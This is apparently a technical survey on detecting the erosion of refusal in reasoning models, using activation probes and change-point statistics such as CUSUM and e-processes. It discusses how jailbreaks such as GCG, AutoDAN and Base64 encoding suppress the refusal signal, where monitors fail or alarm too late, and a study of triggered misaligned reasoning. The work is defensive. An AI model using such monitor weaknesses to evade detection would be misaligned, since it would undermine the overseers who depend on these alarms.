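SALO's advantage is large on Mistral and small on Qwen. Taking the maximum seems to matter more than the shape of the filters. On Llama, filters that covered a single layer and token still caught 80% of GCG attacks, but replacing the maximum with an average cut detection of AutoDAN from 100% to zero. Averaging did much better in the experiments on reasoning traces, perhaps because signs of harm there are spread over many tokens instead of a few words in the prompt.

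A direction read at the last token detected 50% of plainly harmful requests in Qwen and none of the GCG attacks, which is consistent with GCG suppressing the signal at the end. SALO fails when the model doesn't detect the harm, for example because it can't decode a request written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits.

SALO is unsuitable for detecting erosion because it scores the prompt's activations, which stay the same however the reasoning unfolds, so the score can't fall. That persistence is what makes it useful against jailbreaks, and SALO could still supply the separate judgement of whether the request called for a refusal. Hu and colleagues tested it only on prompts to ordinary chat models, so how well it would work on reasoning models is unknown.

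### Does a falling score mean a loss of refusal?

Yin and colleagues trained their refusal probe on just 256 examples, all taken at the last token of the closing template. The probe still did well on JailbreakBench, a second set of harmful requests, but that test doesn't show what the score means in the middle of a trace.

The high plateau before the cliff is therefore doubtful evidence of refusal. If it reflects only harmful subject matter, the model may have had no refusal to lose, and an alarm would be detecting a change in token position.

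One check is that benign prompts show no cliff at the same template tokens. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training pushes the score on benign prompts towards 0, and a probability near 0 has little room to drop. Logits would make the comparison fairer. Harmful requests that the same model refuses would be an even better control, because they would have the same template and similar subject matter but a different outcome.

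Another check is to train new probes on activations from the middle of traces. Ri and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of 20 evenly spaced positions in prompts. In a trace, each probe would learn to separate requests the model will later refuse from those it will answer. If a probe trained in the middle works there and the end-trained probe doesn't, the information about refusal is present in a different form than at the end. If both fail, a linear probe can't find that information at that point.

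The pattern of errors also helps to distinguish a fading signal from a failing probe. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) tested a model that reasons in vectors instead of words, using a separate probe at each of six reasoning positions. The inputs were 1,000 with a trigger for misaligned reasoning and 1,000 ordinary ones. From the first position to the last, the number of triggered inputs the probes missed rose from 113 to 437, while the number of ordinary inputs they classified correctly stayed just over 900. If the probes were getting worse, they would probably make more mistakes on both groups. This comparison is less informative for a single probe used at every position, because the refusal signal could move to another direction without fading and produce the same pattern of errors.

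Training and test data must also come from different prompts. Otherwise, a probe can score well by memorising the outcome of each prompt. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies how models respond to disruptions in their reasoning, describes a check that kept all continuations of a question together in either the training set or the test set. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points, so those probes relied little on memorised questions. The risk may be larger for refusal, because the prompt alone often predicts the outcome.

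Interventions are the strongest evidence because they test whether changing the signal changes the answer. Switching off the refusal suppression heads made harmful answers less common, which supports the reading of the signal at the end of the trace. Testing the plateau would require lowering the signal there and sampling new continuations.

Yin and colleagues also provided some indirect evidence by fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drop from the plateau. In R1-Llama-8B, this cut harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 32% to 5%, while training on all 40,000 examples reduced them to 2.5%. They didn't compare this with training on 700 randomly chosen examples, so it's unclear how much selecting for large drops helped.

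### Predicting the answer before the reasoning ends

One reason to monitor activations instead of the reasoning text is that they can better predict whether the final answer will be safe. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* compares the two on harmful requests. Its activation monitor was a logistic regression on the last-layer activation, compressed to 50 numbers. For s1.1-7B, this probe had F1 scores of 69, 71 and 74 on three benchmarks, while the best text-based monitors tested scored 52, 52 and 65. F1 balances false alarms against misses, with safe answers as the class to detect. In a smaller test on 60 traces, a probe trained on 100 examples also beat GPT-4.1, which had the same examples in its prompt, and a group of seven graduate students.

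The advantage is less clear in other models. For R1-Llama-8B, the probe's F1 was 58 against 52 for the best text classifier, but the text classifier scored higher, 61 to 54, on a measure that covers all thresholds. More recent language models still seem to do worse than probes. In tests by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, the best of three such models had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.88, depending on which model's traces it read, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for max-pooled probes trained on the models' own traces. However, the language models received only the reasoning, while the probes also used activations from the prompt.

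Activations can predict the answer well before the trace ends, with some loss of accuracy. In s1.1-7B, probes given 30 to 40 sentences reached an F1 of about 50 to 60 when predicting the answer 50 sentences later. With five sentences or fewer, F1 fell to between 35 and 40 when predicting far ahead, compared with 27 for guessing. Surprisingly, probes trained only on complete traces did better on partial ones than probes trained for that purpose. This eases the position problem a little, since a probe trained at the end of the reasoning worked in the middle. It isn't direct evidence that the refusal-cliff probe would too, because that probe learned from tokens after the reasoning and from requests of two very different kinds.

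### Labelling the start of erosion

To measure detection delay, one needs to know when erosion began. The refusal score can't supply this label itself, because the detector would then be marking its own work. Resampling offers an independent one. Let c(t) be the share of continuations sampled from step t that end in compliance. A simple definition is

onset = first t at which c(t) is above 0.5

provided that most continuations from the prompt alone end in refusal. Otherwise there was no refusal to lose.

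This definition can easily produce false onsets by chance. If the true compliance rate is 30% at every step, a majority of eight continuations will comply about 6% of the time, so the chance of at least one false onset over 20 steps is about 70%. A stricter version takes the first step from which c(t) stays above 0.5 for the rest of the trace. This removes most false onsets and matches the idea of a lasting fall.

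Subhnil and colleagues used a similar rule to find the step at which a failing maths trace becomes unrecoverable. At each step they estimated the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, then picked the first step where this share was at most 10% and stayed there. They sampled 8 to 16 continuations for most traces, and chose the threshold so that one success in 16 wouldn't count as recovery. More than half of the failing traces were unrecoverable from the start, which for refusal would correspond to a model that was going to comply before it wrote anything.

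Both strict definitions depend on later parts of the trace, so they work for labelling finished traces but not for live detection. Subhnil and colleagues proved that no probe can recover such a label exactly from the text so far if later text could still alter it, so a live detector can at best estimate whether the change will last.

Alternatively, a person or a language model can mark the first sentence that makes an excuse, just as annotators of maths traces mark the first invalid step. Annotation is useful for finding out what happened in the text, but resampling is better for establishing when the outcome changed, because a model can recover from an invalid step and most switches between refusing and complying language have no significant effect on the answer. People also find annotation hard. In the study with graduate students, those who had seen labelled examples did worse than those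 who hadn't, apparently because they picked up on superficial cues such as length. One student estimated that studying all 100 examples properly would take 20 hours.

In the maths study, probes mostly located the onset no better than a rule that ignores activations. The unrecoverable step typically comes 70 to 75% of the way through the trace, so the study compared its probes with a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the trace. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to point to the step failed to beat this rule in all ten runs. Noisy labels may partly explain this, and an average of five such probes did beat the rule in one of two training set-ups. The same comparison is essential for refusal, because a rule that always guesses "at the closing template" would locate every refusal cliff.

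Resampling eight continuations from each of 50 sentences takes 400 continuations per trace. Subhnil and colleagues simulated a search that needs fewer, which samples a coarse set of steps and then repeatedly halves the interval containing the change. It came within two steps of the label in 80% of cases and needed an average of 6.6 cut points per trace. These results are somewhat optimistic because the search reused the continuations that defined the labels.

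## How CUSUM works and what it guarantees

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for industrial quality control. It needs only one addition per score. Under certain assumptions, no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case detection delay. Refusal scores violate some of those assumptions, so some of CUSUM's guarantees may not hold for them.

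### The evidence in one score

As an invented example, suppose a probe gives refusal logits on a harmful request. The logits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean is 2 while the model is inclined to refuse and 1 after that inclination erodes, so the two distributions are N(2,1) and N(1,1). As a probability, the typical refusal score falls only from 0.88 to 0.73, a drop that one reading can't reveal.

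A logit of 0.7 could come from either distribution, but it is more likely after erosion. The likelihood ratio f1(x)/f0(x) measures how much more likely, where f0 and f1 are the probability densities before and after the change. The ratios of independent scores multiply, so their logarithms add up. The increment in CUSUM is therefore the log-likelihood ratio:

z(x) = ln[f1(x) / f0(x)]

For the two normal distributions this becomes

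z(x) = [(x − 2)² − (x − 1)²] / 2 = 1.5 − x

A logit below the midpoint of 1.5 counts as evidence for erosion, and one above it counts against. The increment averages −0.5 before the change and +0.5 after it. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, point out that the average is negative before the change and positive after it for any two different distributions. The average after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between them, the usual measure of how easily data from one distribution can be told from the other. D is also the signal's information rate, which is 0.5 nats per score in this example (a nat is the unit of evidence when using natural logarithms).

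### Why the sum resets

The obvious next step is to add up the increments and wait for a high total. But the total drifts downwards for as long as nothing is wrong. After 500 normal steps it would be around −250, and at +0.5 per step it would take another 500 steps to get back to zero. A long period of healthy scores would hide the erosion that follows. CUSUM avoids this by never letting the sum go below zero:

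S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z(x_t)), with S_0 = 0

It raises an alarm at the first step where S_t reaches a threshold h. The table follows seven logits through the calculation.

| Step | Logit | Increment | Plain sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | −1.1 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −1.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1.3 |
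| 7 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The reset also has a statistical justification. If we knew the change came at step 4, the evidence for it would be the sum of the increments from step 4 onwards, which is 2.6. Since we don't know the step, we can calculate this sum for every possible starting point and take the largest. The recursion with the reset gives exactly that maximum without storing past scores. The step after the last zero is then the most likely start of the erosion, so a reviewer knows where in the trace to look.

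The Shewhart chart, an older method from quality control, tests each measurement separately. To average one false alarm per 1,000 steps in the example, it would have to raise an alarm only when a logit falls below −1.09. After erosion, only about 1.8% of logits are that low, so the average wait is about 55 steps, compared with about 14 for CUSUM. CUSUM loses this advantage when the drop is large. If the logits fell to around −2, the Shewhart chart would need little more than one step.

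### The threshold and false alarms

A higher threshold h makes false alarms rarer. The usual measure is the average run length, the mean number of steps before a false alarm when no change occurs. For CUSUM, this average is at least e^h, so h = ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 guarantees at least 1,000 steps on average.

A gambling argument shows why. Before each score, a gambler stakes one new dollar on erosion starting with that score, and each new score multiplies all the open stakes by its likelihood ratio. If nothing has changed, the ratio averages exactly 1, so the bets are fair and the gambler's total holdings equal, on average, the number of dollars staked. When CUSUM reaches 6.9, at least one stake is worth e^6.9, or about $1,000. The gambler must therefore have staked at least $1,000 on average by the time of the alarm, which takes at least 1,000 steps at one dollar per step. The Shiryaev–Roberts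 rule instead raises its alarm when the total holdings reach a threshold, whereas CUSUM uses only the largest stake.

The argument uses f0 but assumes nothing about how the scores behave after erosion. A wrong guess about f1 can therefore delay or prevent an alarm, but the bound on false alarms still holds. If f0 is wrong, the bound fails because the bets are no longer fair. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) notes that most research sets the false-alarm rate for one given pre-change distribution. Relying on a single distribution is a strong assumption for refusal scores, whose normal level may differ from task to task.

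The bound is also quite loose, because the sum usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. David Siegmund's standard approximation, which allows for these jumps, gives an average run length of about 6,400 steps at h = 6.9, and a threshold of about 5.1 would be enough for 1,000 steps. Average run length also differs from a per-trace false-alarm rate because it is measured in steps, regardless of where one trace ends and the next begins.

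### The shortest possible delay

After the change, the sum climbs by D per step on average, so it takes roughly h/D steps to reach the threshold. In the example, this is 6.9/0.5, or about 14 steps. This first-order estimate ignores the overshoot, and its relative error shrinks as the threshold grows. With the lower threshold of 5.1, Siegmund's approximation gives a delay of 10 or 11 steps.

Could a cleverer rule be faster? The answer depends on how one measures the delay, because no rule is best for every possible change point. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, chose a pessimistic measure. For each change point he took the expected delay after the least favourable sequence of earlier scores, and then the largest of these values over all change points. This is the worst-case delay. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, summarise his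 result. Any rule with an average run length of at least γ has a worst-case delay of at least about

ln(γ) / D

and CUSUM with h = ln γ achieves this as γ becomes large.

The logarithm makes a low rate of false alarms fairly cheap. Raising γ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles the delay, from 14 steps to 28. The size of the drop has a larger effect. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by δ,

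D = δ² / (2σ²)

so halving the drop makes the delay four times as long. If the typical logit fell from 2 to 1.5, CUSUM would need about 55 steps, but only three or four if it fell to 0. A probe that separates the two states better therefore helps more than a small change to the threshold.

Lorden's result is asymptotic. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that Page's rule is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for every γ, as long as the threshold makes the average run length exactly γ. Both results assume that the scores are independent, that f0 and f1 are known, and that the change is permanent.

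*Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (Pollak, 1985) uses a milder measure, the expected delay given that the rule hasn't raised an alarm before the change. This measure takes the worst case only over the change point and averages over the earlier scores. For CUSUM the two measures are equal. The worst moment for a change is when the sum is at zero, because any positive value is closer to the alarm threshold, and the sum always starts at zero. Simulating traces in which erosion starts at the first step therefore measures the worst-case delay. Under Pollak's measure CUSUM is still optimal to first order, but variants of the Shiryaev–Roberts rule come closer to the exact optimum. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, CUSUM tends to be faster for early changes and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule for late ones.

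*Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) connects these measures to different assumptions about how the change point arises. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain such a connection using an adversary who chooses when the change happens. Lorden's measure fits an adversary who can see the observations, and Pollak's fits one who knows only how well the rule performs. In a reasoning trace, the change point could depend on the observed history even without an attacker, because an excuse may follow from earlier sentences that also shaped the earlier scores. This makes Lorden's measure the safer choice.

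### Scores that depend on each other

Refusal scores within a trace are not independent, especially when they come from overlapping windows, and this can weaken CUSUM's guarantee. For example, if a faulty pipeline delivers every score twice, the evidence is double-counted, so the sum reaches the threshold of 6.9 with only 3.45 nats of real evidence. The guaranteed average run length then drops from 1,000 steps to about 63.

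Lai extended the theory to dependent data in 1998, and *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) describes his approach. The increment uses the density of each score given all the earlier ones, in place of f0(x) and f1(x). The gambler's bets are then fair again, so the bound e^h still holds. The delay is about ln(γ)/I, where I is the value the average increment converges to after the change. Lai's theorem requires the average to converge reliably whatever the earlier scores were.

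Correlation between scores can make detection much slower. Suppose the means and standard deviations stay as in the example, but the scores follow a first-order autoregressive process, where neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9 and the correlation fades with distance. The long-run information rate then falls from 0.5 to about 0.026 nats per score, and the first-order delay rises from 14 steps to around 260. The first score after a sudden fall still provides about 2.6 nats, because a jump stands out in a series that normally moves smoothly.

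In this example the correct increment depends on whether the change has only just happened. Page's recursion uses the same increment regardless of when the change began, so it no longer gives the maximum over starting points. Tartakovsky and colleagues note that the recursion generally fails for dependent data. Lai's remedy was to calculate the maximum directly, but only over starting points in a recent window of m steps. He also replaced the average run length with a limit α on the probability of a false alarm within any stretch of m steps. The threshold

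h = ln(2m/α)

is enough to guarantee this. With a window of 50 steps and α = 1%, the threshold is 9.2, and for the original independent scores the delay would be about 18 steps.

Finding the conditional densities is the hard part. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes change-point detection for a different stream, in which each completed interaction with a model supplies one score. This could reveal, for example, that a model refuses less often after an update. Xie treats independent scores as the simplest case and suggests that a change in a score's distribution given the past may be more relevant. Independence is probably even less realistic within a single trace, where every token builds on the ones before it.

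### When the size of the drop is unknown

The example assumes that erosion always lowers the typical logit to 1. In practice a developer may have a good idea of the normal distribution but not of how far the logits will fall. One answer is the generalized likelihood ratio, which estimates the drop from the same scores that it tests. If the normal mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, the statistic is

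G_t = max over k of (sum of 2 − x_i from step k to step t)² / [2(t − k + 1)]

where only sums above zero count, because the monitor is looking for a fall. For the seven logits in the table, the best starting point is again step 4. The four logits from there on are a total of 4.6 below normal, so G is 4.6²/8, or about 2.6. The estimated new mean is 0.85.

Lorden proved that a rule of this type is optimal to first order for every size of drop. But a maximum over many possible drops is more likely to reach a given threshold by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. If drops smaller than 1 are ignored, Lorden's bound raises the threshold from 6.9 to about 10, and the delay in the example grows from 14 steps to 20. Bartroff and Tartakovsky call this bound overly pessimistic, so the actual increases are probably smaller. The rule also has no simple recursion and needs all the past scores, or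 at least a window of them.

An option that takes less computation is to choose the smallest drop worth detecting and run an ordinary CUSUM designed for it. If the true mean after erosion is 0, the increment 1.5 − x averages 1.5 and the delay is about 4.6 steps, compared with 3.5 for a CUSUM designed for a drop to 0. The rule can also detect drops slightly smaller than the one it was designed for. But if the mean falls only to 1.6, the increment averages −0.1 and the sum keeps drifting back to zero, so almost every alarm would be due to chance. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that designing for the least favourable case can work considerably better than the generalized likelihood ratio at moderate rates of false alarms. That makes it a sensible first choice for refusal scores, since nobody has published a distribution of drops for them.

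### Running CUSUM on an imperfect score

A probe doesn't output a true log-likelihood ratio. Its training sets a scale that suits classification, and it may throw away useful information. Itkin derives the delay of a CUSUM that runs on any score. Let Y be the score after subtracting a constant, with a sign such that Y is negative on average before the change and positive after it. Find the number ω > 0 for which

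average of e^(ωY) before the change = 1

For the true log-likelihood ratio ω is 1. For other scores it converts the units of the score into nats as far as false alarms are concerned. The average run length grows like e^(ωh), so

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / (ω × average of Y after the change)

The denominator is the score's information rate. Itkin proves that this rate never exceeds D, and that it equals D only if the score is the log-likelihood ratio up to a constant factor and an added constant. If Y is roughly normal with standard deviation σ and averages −m before the change and +m after it, the rate is 2m²/σ².

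The formula distinguishes two kinds of error. In one, the increment has the right form and only the threshold is wrong. Suppose that the logits in the example have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, but the monitor still uses 1.5 − x and a threshold of 6.9. Then ω is 0.25 and the guaranteed average run length is only about 6 steps. Siegmund's approximation puts the actual average near 54, still far below 1,000. Raising the threshold to 27.6 restores the guarantee, with a delay of about 55 steps. No other rule could do much better with such noisy logits, because the increment already has the right form.

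If a monitor discards information, no threshold can recover it. Suppose the monitor records only whether each logit is below 1.5, which happens 31% of the time before erosion and 69% after it. The information rate falls from 0.5 to 0.31 nats, and the delay grows from 14 steps to 22. Multiplying a score by 10, by contrast, does not change the rate. A monitor should therefore pass the logit itself to CUSUM rather than a yes-or-no verdict on each token.

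Experiments are needed to measure how far a real probe falls short of D. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) describes rules that use an approximate ratio and gives a factor that limits the extra delay. The paper does not claim that these rules are optimal, because the classical theorems apply only to the true ratio. For the same reason, a CUSUM on probe scores should not be assumed optimal.

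### Using prior knowledge of when erosion happens

CUSUM treats the change point as completely unknown, whereas Shiryaev's 1963 approach gives it a probability distribution. Karunamuni and Zhang, in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, summarise the result for a change that has the same probability ρ of occurring at each step. In that case, stopping once the posterior probability that the change has already happened exceeds a fixed level gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of stopping too early.

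With ρ = 0.01, meaning that erosion starts after 100 steps on average, this probability rises from 0.7% after step 3 to 7% after step 5 and 29% after step 7 for the seven logits in the table. An operator may find this easier to interpret than a CUSUM of 2.6. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated the rule with the same ρ and a shift of one standard deviation, as in the example. The average delay was about 7 steps when 12% of alarms came before the change, 14 when 0.56% did, and 28 when 0.00056% did. Between the last two settings, false alarms fell a thousandfold and the delay doubled, in line with the logarithm in Lorden's bound.

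The prior is hard to choose. A constant ρ implies that every trace erodes if it runs long enough, but most traces probably never do. If only one trace in ten ever erodes, the 29% in the example becomes about 4%. The method also works with other priors, such as one that puts more weight on the end of the reasoning. But a prior estimated from one model's ordinary failures could be badly wrong for another model or a new kind of prompt. The calculated probabilities would then be wrong too, so CUSUM is safer when the prior is a guess.

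### Which losses of refusal are change-point problems?

The refusal cliff occurs at a known place, so a single check there is more suitable than CUSUM, which can raise a false alarm at any step. In the example, a check that flags logits below −1.09 would flag one healthy trace in 1,000 and catch 82% of the traces in which the logit has dropped to around −2.

If refusal is missing from the start, there is no change to detect. Every score is then evidence about whether the whole trace comes from a model inclined to refuse. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, adds up the same increments as CUSUM but without a reset, and stops when the sum reaches either an upper or a lower limit. It needs about 9 scores on average to tell traces with logits around 2 from traces with logits around 1, with a 1% chance of error in each direction. A test with a fixed number of scores would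 need 22. Tartakovsky and colleagues note that for independent data, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer scores on average under either hypothesis.

CUSUM would also raise an alarm on such a trace, as if the change had happened at the first step. Either test would flag harmless requests too, so both need a separate check that the request is harmful.

CUSUM is designed to detect a sudden fall at an unpredictable point in the reasoning, such as the start of a series of excuses. It can also detect a gradual fall, but takes longer. If the average logit declines from 2 by 0.01 per step, the average increment is negative for the first 50 steps. Ignoring noise, the sum would reach 6.9 about 87 steps after the decline began, when the average logit has fallen to 1.13. The classical guarantees don't cover gradual falls, because the scores keep changing after the change point.

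Even a sudden fall at an unknown time can come too late to catch. The standard theory assumes that the new distribution lasts indefinitely and counts a late alarm only as a longer delay. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) warns that this may be the wrong criterion when a change lasts for a limited time and an alarm after its end is of little use. A reasoning trace is such a case if the alarm has to come before the answer begins. When the refusal signal falls k tokens before the answer, the evidence available by then averages k × D nats, so CUSUM can catch the fall in time only if

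k × D ≥ ln γ, roughly

Lai's theory contains a similar condition, since his window must span at least |ln α|/I steps.

Detection is unreliable when the condition is only just met. With D = 0.5 and γ = 1,000, the condition requires the fall to come 14 tokens before the answer, but the sum is random and reaches the threshold within 14 steps only about half the time. For a 90% chance, the fall would have to come about 25 tokens before the answer. If it comes five tokens before, meeting the condition requires D to be at least 1.4 nats per token, which is a drop of about 1.7 standard deviations if the scores are independent and normal. A steep refusal cliff might well be that large, but CUSUM would probably not detect a slight weakening in the last sentence of the trace until the answer had begun.

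## Controlling false alarms within one reasoning trace

CUSUM's classical guarantee concerns the average run length, which is the average number of steps before a false alarm. But a user cares about whether a false alarm will interrupt their request. The per-trace false-alarm rate measures this directly, as the share of unchanged traces on which the detector raises at least one alarm. This rate can be very high even when the average run length is reasonably long.

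### From run length to a rate per trace

When nothing changes, the time until CUSUM's first false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, according to *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*. A trace of n steps therefore has a false alarm with a probability of about

1 − e^(−n/γ)

where γ is the average run length. With γ = 1,000, about 18% of safe 200-step traces raise an alarm, and so do 86% of safe 2,000-step traces. To bring the rate for 200 steps down to 1%, the average run length has to be close to 20,000.

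The delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length. In the running example, where the typical logit falls from 2 to 1 and each score after the fall adds 0.5 nats of evidence, the first-order delay rises from 14 steps to about 20. For a 90% chance of an alarm in time, the fall has to come about 33 steps before the answer begins, instead of 25.

The exponential formula is an approximation, and an average alone can hide a lot of early alarms. Imagine a rule that raises an alarm at the first step on half of all safe traces and at step 1,999 on the rest. Its average run length is 1,000, but it would be useless. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proved that a broad class of rules can't behave like this. For a CUSUM that uses true likelihood ratios and a threshold of h = ln b,

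P(false alarm by step t) ≤ t/b

so b = 20,000, or h = 9.9, guarantees at most 1% over 200 steps. This bound is again loose. By Siegmund's approximation a threshold of 8.0 would do, with a delay of about 16 steps.

False alarms are still usually controlled through the average run length, which is the mean time to a false alarm. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM to end a model's reasoning once its uncertainty has settled. The paper sets the threshold at ln γ, which controls only the average run length, although the important question in that application is whether a given trace stops too early.

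The formula can also underestimate false alarms in real data. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applied change detection to patients who had had heart attacks. With an average run length of 180 measurements, the formula predicts a false alarm within 60 measurements for 28% of stable patients, but 39% of the survivors had one. With an average run length of 1,203, the prediction was 5% and the actual figure was 23%. The paper attributes this to survivors' potassium levels also changing, though by less. The formula may well underestimate false alarms for refusal scores too if a model's inclination to refuse dips and recovers in traces that end safely.

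Trace length also complicates false-alarm control. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) compares three targets: a minimum average run length, a limit on the chance of a false alarm by a given step, and a limit on that chance over an endless stream. Meeting the third target also meets the other two. A CUSUM with a constant threshold can't meet it, because its chance of a false alarm approaches 1 as the stream gets longer.

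In practice a developer can cap the length of a trace and set b to the cap divided by the tolerated rate. With a cap of 32,000 steps and a rate of 1%, the threshold is 15.0 and the delay in the example about 30 steps. Short traces then pay for a length they never reach. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, let the threshold rise during the stream instead:

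h(n) = ln[ζ(r) × n^r / α]

Here α is the tolerated false-alarm probability, r is any number above 1, and ζ(r) is the sum of 1/k^r over all positive whole numbers k. For r = 1.1 and α = 1%, the threshold starts at 7.0, reaches 12.8 at step 200, and stays below 15.0 for nearly 1,500 steps. The false-alarm probability is at most 1% for traces of any length.

### Testing a trace by betting

All these thresholds assume that the developer knows how refusal scores behave on safe traces, but betting methods require less knowledge. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets, score by score, that the trace is not safe. If the trace is safe, the bets must be fair or unfavourable to the gambler. The gambler's holdings then form an e-process, a non-negative quantity whose average on safe traces is at most 1 no matter when monitoring stops.

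Ville's inequality turns this into a false-alarm guarantee:

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α on a safe trace) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching $100. If this happened on more than 1% of safe traces, the average holdings on quitting would exceed $1, contradicting the definition. An alarm at $100 therefore has a per-trace false-alarm rate of at most 1%, however long the trace.

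For example, suppose that on safe traces the refusal score x, a probability between 0 and 1, averages at least 0.8 at each step given everything before it. The gambler can multiply the holdings by

L = 1 + 2 × (0.8 − x)

at each step. A score of 0.9 shrinks them by a fifth and a score of 0.3 doubles them. On safe traces L averages at most 1 whatever the exact distribution, and the scores need not be independent. If a trace opens with seven scores of 0.3, one dollar becomes $128 and the alarm goes off. The assumption of 0.8 is still a substantial one, and a harmless request on which the refusal score is naturally low would violate it immediately.

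The protection against repeated checking matters in practice. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared detectors on streams of ratings that language models gave to other models' output. A rolling z-test, which does not correct for repeated checking, raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in another. An e-process did so on about 3% and needed no calibration data. A calibrated Page–Hinkley test, which is closely related to CUSUM, also kept false alarms within its limit but missed one subtle drift. However, those streams run across many separate evaluations, and scores within one reasoning trace may be harder to model.

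An e-process started at the first token tests whether the trace as a whole is bad. It is poor at detecting that a good trace has turned bad because its value shrinks during a long healthy stretch, just as a plain sum of increments does without CUSUM's reset.

### Restarting the bet at every step

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, adapted betting to change points by giving the gambler a new dollar at every step, as in the argument for CUSUM's run length. An e-detector is a non-negative quantity M whose average on safe traces, at any stopping time τ, satisfies

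average of M at τ ≤ average of τ

In other words, it may grow by one dollar per step on average, while an e-process has a fixed budget of one dollar. One can track either the largest bet (C) or the sum of all bets (R):

C_t = L_t × max(C_{t−1}, 1)

R_t = L_t × (R_{t−1} + 1)

If L is the likelihood ratio, C is CUSUM on a multiplicative scale and R is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. Raising an alarm when either statistic reaches b gives an average run length of at least b, for the same reason as before. Ramdas's limit of t/b on early alarms also applies.

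L can be something other than a likelihood ratio, such as the bounded bet from the previous example. With this bet, after a long run of scores at 0.9, C needs 15 scores of 0.3 to reach 20,000, while R needs 12. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum, R, when both use the same threshold, because it is never slower. They demonstrated the method on point differences in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games, assuming only that no difference exceeded 80 points. It detected an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

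Restarting can also limit the chance of any false alarm in a trace if the gambler divides a single dollar among the possible starting points instead of receiving a new dollar at each one. With 200 possible starts, each gets half a cent, which has to grow 20,000-fold to reach $100. The natural log of 20,000 is 9.9, so the threshold is 9.9 nats, the same as before.

The shares need not be equal. If developers expect erosion at a particular step, they can give that step a tenth of the total. Detecting a fall there then takes only 6.9 nats of evidence, which saves about six steps in the example. A bad guess slows detection at other steps but doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee, provided the developers fix the shares before seeing the trace. If the trace has no maximum length, the shares must shrink towards zero, and the delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the time before the change.

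Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, assume nothing about the distribution of normal scores. Their detector uses each score's rank among the scores so far. Without restarts, such a method's detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. In simulations with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, restarting cut the delay by a factor of about 350 for the latest change times they tested.

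Ranks are less suitable for short traces. An early fall in the score gives almost no evidence of a change, because one of the first five scores has to be the lowest even if nothing has changed. The theory also requires the scores before the change to be independent and have a constant distribution. Refusal scores that climb gradually to a plateau would break that condition even without erosion.

### Learning the evidence from labelled traces

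A developer with enough examples can estimate the likelihood ratio directly. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) did this to stop AI agents whose final output would be wrong, using the scores that a separate verifier model gave to each action. The same procedure would work with refusal scores and traces labelled as safe or harmful.

For each step t, a classifier learns to predict from all the scores up to t whether the trace will turn out to be safe. Its output g_t is an estimated probability. Bayes' rule converts this into a likelihood ratio:

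M_t = [(1 − g_t) / g_t] × [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the share of safe traces in the training data. If 90% of the traces are safe and the classifier gives this one a 30% chance, M is 21. The scores so far are then 21 times as likely on a harmful trace as on a safe one. The classifier sees the whole history, so the method doesn't require independent scores.

If the ratios were exact, M would be an e-process, and Ville's threshold of 1/α would keep the per-trace false-alarm rate at or below α. With estimated ratios, M may not be an e-process, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold using a separate calibration set of safe traces. They recorded the highest value of M on each trace and chose a cautious estimate of the level that only a share α of safe traces would exceed. The per-trace false-alarm rate is then at most α for all but a small share δ of possible calibration sets.

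This calibration step works for any running statistic, including CUSUM. A developer can run CUSUM over each safe trace in the calibration set, record its peak, and choose the threshold from the peaks. The false-alarm guarantee then holds even if scores within a trace are correlated and traces vary in length, as long as the traces are independent of one another and resemble those in use. This is probably the most practical way to give CUSUM a per-trace guarantee on refusal scores, but it controls only false alarms and doesn't establish CUSUM's classical results on delay.

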